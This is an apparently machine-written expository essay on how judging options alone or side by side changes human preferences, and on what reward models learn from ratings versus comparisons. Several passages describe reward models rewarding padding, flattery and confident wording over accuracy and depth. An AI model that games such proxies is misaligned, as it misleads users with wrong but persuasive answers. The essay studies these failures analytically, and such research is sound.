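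The donations were hypothetical. Participants who saw one charity could give it up to $500, while those who saw both had to split $500 between A and B. The shared limit probably widened the gap in joint evaluation, since each extra dollar for A left less for B, but it can't explain why A came out ahead.

The second experiment, with 201 people, varied the charities' overhead. Three charities saved five lives per $1,000. People in the joint condition saw one of them next to charity D, which saved only two lives per $1,000 but spent 5% on administration.

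| Overhead of the charity that saves five lives | Donation when seen alone | Donation when seen next to D | Donation to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

People who saw charity D alone would give it $316. The charity in the top row had the same overhead and saved more than twice as many lives, but people who saw it alone would give slightly less, a difference that could easily be chance. So the number of lives saved had no detectable influence in separate evaluation. People who saw both charities gave six times as much to the one that saved more lives.

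Joint evaluation gave more weight to lives, but overhead still mattered. As overhead rose from 5% to 90%, the better charity's lead over D shrank from $298 to $80, and at 90% the lead was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The researchers conclude that people value low overhead for its own sake, though they cannot rule out that participants took high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

With environmental charities, only half of the reversal was clear. The more effective charity cut carbon dioxide emissions by 500 tons per $1,000 and had 60% overhead, while the other cut them by 200 tons and had 5% overhead. People who saw only one charity gave more if it was the one with low overhead ($230 against $129). People who saw both gave more to the more effective charity ($240 against $181), but that difference could be chance. The shift between separate and joint evaluation is significant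 (p = 0.004). Perhaps 500 tons and 200 tons mean little to most people even when they see both figures.

The last experiment used only charity D and changed a few words in its description. People who read that it saved "2 lives" per $1,000 would give $287, while people who read that it saved 2 of every 10 lives at risk would give $224 (p = 0.03). The second wording makes the charity less appealing because it draws attention to the eight lives not saved.

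Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman reported in 2016 that people who evaluated job candidates jointly relied more on each candidate's past performance, while those who evaluated candidates separately relied more on gender stereotypes about the task. A candidate's gender is usually obvious from one application, but a test score may mean little without another score to compare it with. Joint evaluation thus reduced the influence of stereotypes that most employers would say they did not want to use.

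### Which explanation fits best

Norm theory complements the evaluability hypothesis by explaining where people get a standard when nobody gives them one. The evaluability hypothesis explains why lacking a standard changes their preferences. In 1998, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed the main competing account, which distinguishes what people want to do from what they think they should do. It holds that people are freer to do what they want when they see one option, and that a direct comparison gives more weight to what they think they should do. On this account, people in the neighbour study want equal treatment but think they should take the extra 100 dollars.

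Both accounts predict the neighbour result. The job-offer result fits the want/should account somewhat better, because business students already know roughly what a good salary is. Hsee and colleagues reply that a comparison could still make a salary easier to judge, which is plausible but would be hard to disprove.

The want/should account is hard to apply because it is often unclear in advance which attribute is the "want" and which is the "should". Hsee and colleagues ask whether programming experience or good grades is the "want" for an employer, and there is no obvious answer. The kind of choice labelled "should" also varies between studies. In the neighbour study it is to take more money for oneself, while in the Denver study it would presumably be to give up a private benefit for cleaner air.

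The account also does not explain why one sentence about the range of distortion removed the CD changer reversal, or why "2 of every 10" lowered donations even though the question of whether to help was the same in both versions. The evaluability hypothesis predicts both results.

*The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, a study of charitable projects at different distances from their fundraising goals, measured ease of evaluation directly. People who saw several projects together rated the one farthest from its goal as much needier than the one closest to its goal (5.92 against 4.70 on average). People who saw one project at a time gave the two similar ratings (5.84 and 5.59). Nearly all of the change came from the project closest to its goal. That project was also the only one whose need people found easier to evaluate when they saw the projects together (4.95 against 4.41, p = 0.02), as the hypothesis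 implies.

The want/should account may still be partly right. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that, in earlier experiments, people took longer over joint evaluations and relied less on feelings and more on quantities. Comparison could encourage people to justify their answers, but a simpler explanation is that two options give them more numbers to work with. Hsee and colleagues accept that want/should conflicts may contribute to the reversals over money and fairness. For the other reversals, the evaluability hypothesis is better supported, because people's preferences changed when researchers changed how easy an attribute was to judge.

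### Changing only the form of the answer

Like the neighbour study, the voting and air-quality studies changed the evaluation scale as well as whether people judged the options jointly or separately. The change of scale might have caused some of these reversals, because scale can reverse preferences even when everyone sees all the options.

In a 1997 experiment with household products, Nowlis and Simonson showed everyone the full set of products at the same time. Some people chose one, while others rated how likely they were to buy each. Choosers tended to prefer cheap, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while raters tended to prefer expensive, higher-quality ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups evaluated the products jointly, so joint versus separate evaluation cannot explain the difference.

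Their explanation is that choices favour attributes that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, while ratings favour attributes that mean more on their own, such as a trusted brand. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 did not weaken the reversal, so a missing frame of reference was probably not the cause. Hsee and colleagues add that most shoppers already know roughly what a microwave costs, and that such a wide range could make a $40 difference look smaller.

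Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had found a similar reversal in 1988, with two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the candidate with better technical skills. Other people saw the same scores with one missing and filled in a number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their numbers implied that they preferred the candidate who was better with people. The researchers concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when matching them.

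Everyone in the studies of dictionaries, programmers, ice cream and dinnerware named a price or a salary, so these studies are the best evidence that evaluation mode matters independently of the type of response. The neighbour study is harder to interpret because choosing might have drawn more attention to the 100-dollar difference than rating, even if the raters had also seen both settlements. For the same reason, annotators who rate two AI responses on one screen may rank them differently from annotators who pick the better one.

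### Which reversals hold up

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered, 403-person replication of three of Hsee's 1998 experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the two options were half a standard deviation apart. Joint effects in the replication use the spread of each person's own price differences, so they are only roughly comparable with the separate ones.

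| Experiment | Lead of the lesser option, separate: 1998 | Same, 2023 | Lead of the greater option, joint: 1998 | Same, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | not tested | not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising half of Hsee's result replicated every time. People who saw only one option again placed a higher value on the scarf, the overfilled cup and the small dinnerware set than others placed on the alternatives. The more obvious half, that people who see both options favor the alternatives, was weaker. For the dinnerware, that effect might not exist, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23.

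*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about this replication at SIPS, a conference on improving psychological research, suggests that the supposed mechanism may be wrong. If people can see that one set contains all of the other and still won't pay more for it, perhaps the effect isn't simply due to their failing to notice the extra pieces.

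That is a fair challenge to Hsee's claim that only the number of intact pieces should matter. Six cups with one saucer are not worth much to most people, and the buyer has to throw away nine broken pieces. Even in 1998, people valued the larger set at only about 2 dollars more in joint evaluation. But the evaluability hypothesis predicts that the extra pieces will count for more, and the breakages for less, when people see both sets. It doesn't require them to prefer the larger set. If the extra pieces had little value to begin with, such a shift would produce a large lead for the small set in separate evaluation and roughly no lead for either in joint evaluation.

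A larger replication of the programmer study had a similar outcome. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, asked 896 Americans to pick a salary from eleven options between "$50,000 or less" and "$150,000 or more". People who saw only one candidate offered about $10,000 more if it was the one with better grades. People who saw both offered the one with better grades only about $1,000 more, an insignificant difference. Seeing both candidates shrank the gap but did not reverse it. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the change was more than three and a half times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

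In both the original study and the replication, most of the shift came from the experienced candidate, who got a much higher salary in joint evaluation because 70 programs looked impressive next to the other candidate's 10. The candidate with good grades got a similar salary in either mode. Wong and Feldman suggest that employers' preferences may have changed since the 1990s. They also note that American universities now generally use a 4-point grade scale, so a 4.9 may have confused some participants. They list two later hiring studies by other researchers, one on salaries and one on age and gender diversity, as successful conceptual replications.

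The best-established finding is therefore that people weigh attributes differently in joint and separate evaluation. The next is that they prefer the lesser option in separate evaluation, which List also found when bidders were spending their own money. Whether people prefer the greater option in joint evaluation depends on how much they value its advantage, which can vary with the product, the decade and the people asked. Neither replication covered the headlines, the neighbours or the charities. Bazerman found the neighbour pattern again with job offers, and the charity researchers found theirs in three experiments, but the headline results have been tested less.

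A model can learn different values from joint and separate judgments even when there is no reversal. A model fitted to Wong and Feldman's separate salaries would score the candidate with better grades much higher, while one fitted to the joint salaries would score the two candidates almost equally. If a third candidate had slightly lower grades and 100 programs, the two models might well give their highest scores to different candidates.

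## Which qualities of an AI response are hard to judge alone

People who judge an AI response have to work out from the text how thorough it is and how many of its claims are true. Participants in the programmer, dictionary and CD changer experiments did not have this difficulty. In the programmer study, for example, they read that a candidate had written 70 programs.

### A missing yardstick or a missing fact

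An attribute can be hard to evaluate, in Hsee and colleagues' sense, even when its value is clear. Suppose a chatbot explains a tax rule in 400 words. Someone who has never read about the rule can see how much detail there is but can't say whether it is thorough or skimpy. As with the dictionary's 20,000 entries, the reader knows the amount but has nothing to compare it with.

Suppose the explanation cites a court case. Whether the case is real is easy to evaluate but hard to verify. Verifiability here means how easily a judge can find out an attribute's value. Any reader knows that a real case is good and an invented one is bad, so according to the evaluability hypothesis, this attribute should be easy to judge, like whether a vase is broken. But a reader can't see whether a case exists the way a buyer can see a crack in a vase.

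Invented citations are a common complaint. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), nearly a quarter of the 87 student comments about chatbots' false or faulty answers concerned wrong or non-existent sources.

A second response helps a reader judge how thorough the first one is. If the second is an 800-word explanation of a tax rule that covers two more exceptions, the first looks thin. A second response helps much less with spotting an invented court case. If it cites the same case, or no case at all, the reader still can't tell that the case is invented. The reader learns that something is wrong only if the two responses contradict each other.

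In the table below, "measured" means researchers have observed how people judge the quality, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the theory but an experiment could still prove it wrong.

| Quality of the response | Can a judge tell from one response? | Does a second response help? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to answer | Yes | Little | First answer measured, second inferred |
| Tone, fluency, formatting, visible slips | Yes | Little | Inferred |
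| Depth and completeness | The judge sees the amount but has no yardstick | Yes | Inferred, with partial support from studies of lectures |
| Efficiency of a plan or program | The judge sees the number of steps but has no yardstick | Yes | Inferred |
| Missing considerations | Only if the judge already knows of them | If the other response includes them | Inferred |
| Factual accuracy | Often not | If the responses disagree | First answer measured, second partly measured |
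| Calibration | No | Hardly | Inferred |

Omissions are the hardest flaw to judge when a reader sees only one response. Advice about quitting a job that never mentions health insurance looks complete to a reader who hasn't thought of insurance. Having a standard to measure the advice against wouldn't help, because the reader doesn't know that anything is missing. If a second response mentions insurance, the reader can see the omission without checking anything. If both leave it out, comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

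Calibration is how well a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If one response gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 60%, a judge comparing them can see that they differ. Even after it rains, one day is little evidence of which source gives trustworthy odds. To judge calibration, people need many answers with known outcomes, which neither a rating nor a comparison normally provides.

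The table describes a judge without special knowledge. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, especially on familiar subjects. Others looked things up on Google or went by intuition. These are the participants' own impressions, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### Lively lectures with little content

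Education researchers met a similar problem in 1973, when Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Doctor Fox". He was charming and funny, but his lecture consisted largely of double talk, invented words and contradictions. The audience still rated it favourably. Everyone saw the same lecture, so the study couldn't show how much higher a lecture with real content would have been rated.

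*An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) tested the effect under controlled conditions. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, two each with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. He delivered one of each pair with enthusiasm and humour and the other flatly. The researchers replaced the points they removed with unrelated stories, circular discussion and descriptions of experiments without their results. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test.

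| Average score | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, lively delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test, lively delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, the ratings hardly depended on content, and none of the differences between those three lectures was significant. This fits Marsh's suggestion that students lack a standard for how much a lecture should cover.

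The flat lectures only partly fit that explanation. Students who watched them had no better standard for coverage than students who watched the lively ones, yet they rated the fullest lecture 13 points above the middle one, a significant difference. They could evidently judge content to some extent on its own, and a lively delivery seems to have kept content from affecting the ratings. A model would learn that content matters from the ratings of flat lectures, but would learn almost nothing about its value from the ratings of lively ones.

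Lively delivery may have deserved some of the credit it received. Students who saw the lively lecture that covered 4 points scored 9.5 on the test, the same as students who saw the flat lecture that covered 26. Ware and Williams caution that a lively lecturer may have made students try harder on the test without teaching them more.

Two later studies suggest that the problem comes partly from what judges are asked. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware analyzed ratings of different aspects of teaching separately. When students had an incentive to learn, delivery affected only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and the amount of content affected their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. Without an incentive, delivery mattered more than content for every aspect. So motivated students who answered specific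 questions could distinguish content from delivery without seeing a second lecture.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original video to new groups of students, who also rated it favourably. But when asked directly, the students did not believe they had learned anything significant. They had noticed that the lecture was empty, but the original questionnaire gave them little chance to report it. A single overall rating of a chatbot's answer could similarly hide the judge's doubts, and a narrower question might reveal them with less effort than a comparison.

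### Confident wording and factual errors

With chatbots, a confident style can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark which of ten kinds of error each response contained, and another group to give the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers' agreement about errors, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious, to 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check.

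Refusals also lowered the overall scores the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt lowered them much less. That alone doesn't show that people overlooked these errors, since they may have minded refusals more. Fluency errors occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, too few to show how much people care about fluency. This suggests that even in 2023 responses rarely differed in fluency.

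To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant. They were also more likely to say that it contained factual errors and contradicted itself, though neither fault depends on the prompt. Noticing the irrelevance apparently lowered their opinion of qualities they hadn't checked.

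In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

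Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. Good answers may sound more assertive because they are good, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the score was due to tone. The error counts are better evidence, though the "true" rates came from the same people who expected assertiveness to mislead.

Confident wording misled crowdworkers in this study even though they always saw two responses to a prompt, from different models, and scored each one. Seeing a second response may still have helped a little, but the study had no group that saw one response at a time for comparison.

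*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites a finding by Steyvers and others that the style, wording and length of an explanation affect users' confidence in an answer regardless of its quality. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Some kinds of fallacy were harder to detect than others, but people were about equally confident in their judgments whether or not a comment was fallacious. If annotators behave similarly, asking them how sure they are would not reveal which errors they have missed.

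### Translations judged alone and side by side

The most direct test of evaluation mode on text comes from machine translation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley et al., 2025) had professional translators mark every error in a translation and label its type and severity, once with the translation shown alone and once with two translations of the same passage side by side. The same three translators judged each translation both ways. Because the task was otherwise the same, the design changes the evaluation mode while keeping the scale fixed, which most studies of AI responses fail to do.

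The researchers measured consistency using errors that appeared in two translations of the same passage. A consistent translator marks such an error in both. The table gives the average consistency for pairs of translation systems that the translators saw side by side in the second round and for all other pairs.

| Pairs of systems | First round, one at a time | Second round, side by side |
|---|---|---|
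| Chinese–English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese–English, other pairs | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English–German, other pairs | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Professional translators who saw one translation at a time usually treated the same mistake differently when it appeared again. When they later compared translations side by side, they became more consistent, even on pairs they never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards, but practice could also explain this gain, since the first round took place in 2023 and the second in 2024. A safer estimate of the effect of the side-by-side view is how much more consistency rose for pairs shown together than for other pairs, which was 21 points for Chinese–English and 15 for English–German.

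Consistent judgments can still be wrong, but the translators also found errors that they had previously missed. In Chinese–English, they marked more major accuracy errors, meaning serious departures from the sense of the original, when they saw two translations. Part of the increase came from translators relabelling some problems of style or terminology as accuracy errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the first round. They suggest that the side-by-side view helps most when only one of the two translations contains the error.

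English–German showed no such increase. Song and colleagues think accurate translation is easier between two closely related languages, which would leave fewer hidden errors for a comparison to expose. This is a guess, since there were only two language pairs.

Ties also became more common when translators scored the two translations of a passage side by side. The translations got equal scores about 7% of the time in both language pairs when scored one at a time, compared with 17% in Chinese–English and 12% in English–German when scored together. Many of the differences in the separate scores presumably arose only because a translator caught a mistake in one version and missed the same mistake in the other.

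The two ways of marking errors still ranked every pair of translation systems in the same order, although the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of similar quality. Missed errors seem to have acted mostly as noise, which averages out over hundreds of passages. In the dictionary experiment, by contrast, the separate judgments leaned systematically towards the intact cover. It may have helped that the translators were experts with a detailed checklist and the original text. A crowdworker who gives a chatbot's answer an overall score has much less to guide them.

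### When two responses disagree

Inconsistencies between answers, or within one, can help chatbot users judge an answer. *RELIC* (2023) describes a system that generates several answers to the same question and shows users how consistent they are, so that users can find and correct claims that the other answers don't support. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies.

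A second response should usually expose more mistakes in the first if it comes from a different model, because two responses from the same model are likely to share mistakes. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions wrong 20% of the time. If two responses make their mistakes independently, the second will contradict a wrong first response 80% of the time, which warns the judge. If the second repeats the first one's mistake half of the time, the judge gets that warning in only 50% of cases.

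Comparisons are also less informative when the responses barely differ. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed people five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles. Each pair contained one summary from each of two models. People favored the same model across an article's five pairs only 46% of the time. The models' summaries were often so alike that the preference depended on which samples people saw.

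When two responses clearly contradict each other, the judge learns only that at least one is wrong. In the yes-or-no example, each response is equally likely to be the wrong one. A judge who looks up the answer will label the pair correctly, perhaps after checking a claim that would have seemed fine alone. A judge who can't or won't still has to pick a winner, and may well pick the response that sounds more certain.

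## What a reward model recovers from ratings and from comparisons

If judges weigh qualities differently in joint and separate evaluation, a reward model trained on comparisons will learn different values from one trained on ratings, even with unlimited data.

A small example shows how. Its numbers are invented, and the results follow from the two loss functions, not from an experiment. Suppose responses differ in only two qualities, each measured from 0 to 1. One quality, $e$, is easy to judge in isolation, such as clarity. The other, $h$, is hard to judge in isolation, such as depth. Judges value a response at

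$$V_{\text{separate}} = 5e + 1h, \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = 5e + 4h.$$

Clarity counts equally in joint and separate judgments, but depth counts four times as much in joint judgments, where judges can see which response has more of it. Response S is clear but shallow, and response J is deep but less clear.

| Response | Clarity ($e$) | Depth ($h$) | Separate value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
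| S | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| J | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

### What each loss function learns

Suppose a judge who sees one response rates it from 1 to 7 by adding 1 to its separate value, with some random variation. S gets an average rating of 5.2 and J gets 3.9. Squared error is smallest when the prediction for each response equals its average label. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the averages are 0.70 and 0.48, so the model learns scores whose sigmoids equal these values, about 0.85 for S and −0.07 for J. The sigmoid changes the spacing between scores but not their order, so this model ranks all responses by $5e + h$.

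For comparisons, let $p$ be the share of judges who choose J over S, and let $d$ be the model's score for J minus its score for S. The average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest when the predicted share $\sigma(d)$ equals the real share $p$. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, J wins $\sigma(5.6 - 4.8)$, or about 69%, of comparisons, and the model learns a difference of 0.8. That difference is all the model can learn from one pair. It learns the separate weights from other pairs, with different mixtures of clarity and depth, and ends up ranking responses by $5e + 4h$.

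If best-of-n has only these two candidates, it returns S when the reward model learned from ratings and J when it learned from comparisons. Both models would give a higher score to a response that was both clearer and deeper than the other. When one response is deeper and the other clearer, the comparison model scores the deeper one higher if its lead in depth is more than 1.25 times its deficit in clarity. For the ratings model, the lead must be more than five times the deficit. J's lead is 1.75 times its deficit, so only the comparison model scores J above S.

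As $n$ grows, best-of-n selects responses closer to the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a response has limited space for clarity and depth, so that $e^2 + h^2$ cannot exceed 1. The response selected with the ratings model then approaches a clarity of 0.98 and a depth of 0.20, while the one selected with the comparison model approaches 0.78 and 0.62.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore argues that a reward model only has to get the order right. But reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty also depends on the gaps between scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that its ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescales, so two reward models that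 rank every pair identically can still produce different chatbots. With $\tau = 0.2$, training with the comparison model multiplies the ratio of J's probability to S's by about 55. Training with the ratings model multiplies the ratio of S's probability to J's by nearly 100.

The evaluation mode creates the disagreement here, not the loss function. If judges rated S and J on the same screen, a model trained with squared error would learn $5e + 4h$. Developers can also build pairs from ratings, as in Lambert's example of UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs high-rated responses with low-rated ones. If judges rate each response alone and a developer turns their ratings into pairs, S will usually be the "chosen" response, and a Bradley–Terry model will learn the separate values.

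More ratings would not reveal that the judges would give depth a weight of 4 in a comparison. A weight of 1 could mean that they care little about depth, or that they care a lot but can't tell how much a response has. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for comparisons. In Xing's model, a judge's choice depends on the difference in value between two responses multiplied by an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to see. Choices alone cannot separate the difference in value from the attention factor, so a 50–50 split may mean that the responses are equally good or that judges missed a large difference.

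Low attention also makes labels less informative. In Xing's model, when attention is low, the information in each label falls in proportion to the square of the attention factor. By the same logic, if random variation is the same in both modes, detecting depth's influence takes about 16 times as many labels when its weight is 1 as when its weight is 4.

### Scores without a zero point

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to recover it. Scores learned from comparisons are identifiable only up to a constant for each prompt, because the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding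 such a function also leaves the ideal result of reinforcement learning unchanged, because every response to the prompt gets the same bonus.

The missing constant therefore doesn't matter when a developer only wants the best available response, but it does when none of the responses is good enough. Two bad responses with joint values of 0.2 and 1.0 would also split the judges 31 to 69, so comparisons can't distinguish them from S and J. Ratings can, because even a judge who barely notices depth would give both a low mark. In this example, ratings therefore provide more information about whether a response is acceptable, but little about how much depth matters, which comparisons do reveal.

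*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) examines how this affects best-of-n. The system returned responses below a minimum standard more than twice as often at $n = 32$ as at $n = 1$, presumably because a larger sample gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. Rho and Lee propose letting judges reject every response. Rejection gets a score of 0, which supplies the missing constant, so a positive score means that people would rather have the response than nothing.

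Comparing responses to different prompts would also help. If judges compare an answer about taxes with an answer about cooking, their choices help determine the difference between the two prompts' constants. With enough such comparisons, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, although developers commonly do so.

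The values a reward model recovers also depend on its assumptions about how people choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine two short clips of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. People would probably prefer the second clip because they consider what happens next. A reward model built on the assumption that people only add up the rewards within each clip would misinterpret these correct labels and rate scraping a wall above driving freely.

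### When the weights depend on the pair

So far, the judges have used the same weights for every pair. In practice, a judge may pay more attention to a quality when the two responses differ greatly on it. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose that people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, which can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

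For example, suppose three responses have grades from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities, and judges comparing two of the responses mostly go by the quality on which those two differ most.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose raters prefer response A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its warmth, each 70% of the time. No single set of scores fits these choices exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win rate means a lead of about 0.85, so A would have to score 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A, which would put A about 2.5 above itself. Xing proves that, in general, scores can fit the choices exactly only if the leads around every such loop add up to zero.

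Training still produces scores when preferences form a cycle. If every pair is equally common, the comparison loss is smallest when each response's predicted average win rate matches its real one. When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three responses have an average win rate of 50%. The model therefore gives them the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a model that could store the three win rates separately. More generally, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

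Equal scores may be reasonable here, since each response has a total grade of 3. But Xing gives an example in which the fit is clearly wrong. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and most judges pick the better response in every pair, but some differences are much easier to see than others. In one version, the win rates are as follows.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
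|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

A is the best response and beats both B and C, but the model ranks B first because B's advantage over C is so obvious that it raises B's average above A's. Side-by-side judgments could therefore still favour qualities that are easy to judge if seeing a second response makes some differences much clearer than others.

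Reward models rarely have such complete data. Sun and colleagues note that judges typically compare each response only once, with one other response. The model has to combine evidence from similar responses to different prompts, so in practice it averages over kinds of response.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in win rates (measured as log odds), compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding questions, where judging quality may take more attention. But the votes combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if every voter is consistent. The effect is also small, so a single score per language model fits these votes well. Comparisons of individual responses may be less consistent, since averaging over thousands of prompts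 hides much of what makes each pair different.

### Learning length instead of depth

A reward model can only reward what it can detect. Suppose it can't detect depth but can count words, and that longer responses in the training data tend to be deeper. For simplicity, let length $\ell$ run from 0 to 1, and let responses of length $\ell$ have an average depth of $\ell$. Length is then the model's best estimate of depth, so it will learn roughly $5e + \ell$ from the ratings and $5e + 4\ell$ from the comparisons.

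A padded response might have a clarity of 0.4, a depth of 0.1 and a length of 0.9. Its joint value is 2.4 and S's is 4.8, so judges who saw the two together would prefer S about 92% of the time. If S has a length of 0.2, the comparison model scores the padded response at 5.6 and S at 4.8, so it ranks the padded response higher. The ratings model still ranks S higher, scoring it at 4.2 and the padded response at 2.9.

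By this calculation, comparisons can make a reward model more vulnerable to padding, because judges care more about depth when they compare and the model gives length the weight that judges give to depth. Ratings are not necessarily safer, since length is easy to see and may impress people who read one response at a time.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which comparison training can give weight to a worthless feature. Winning responses may have more of it on average, or it may often accompany a quality that judges do value, as length accompanies depth here. More data of the same kind won't correct either problem. Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a feature such as length, and choose the winner at random. A developer who discards every pair that judges call equal may therefore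 lose some of the best evidence that length has no value in itself.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how badly a robot can perform when its reward model learns a substitute for the true reward. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on more than 50,000 comparisons each, labeled using a known true reward. In the feeding task, the model predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly. But most of the training examples showed a spoon approaching the patient's mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. A robot trained on this reward would carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the success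 rates were 1% and 97%.

Reward models for chatbots have similar weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority view of three people. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the models' preferences (+0.36).

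The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses used lists or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The responses with lists may have had better content, or people may have liked the lists themselves. A model trained only on the choices can't distinguish between these two causes.

If a reward model can't detect depth or accuracy, stopping it from rewarding one substitute, such as length, may lead it to reward another more, such as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and contained more factual errors. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty.

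### Evaluation mode as a hidden variable

Developers often combine data from several sources. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. Evaluation mode also fits this definition, because the input normally includes the prompt and the response but not whether the judge saw an alternative.

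They prove that when hidden context varies, and given unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, the voting rule that put B above A in Xing's example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures, because the rule can reject an option that beats every other option head to head.

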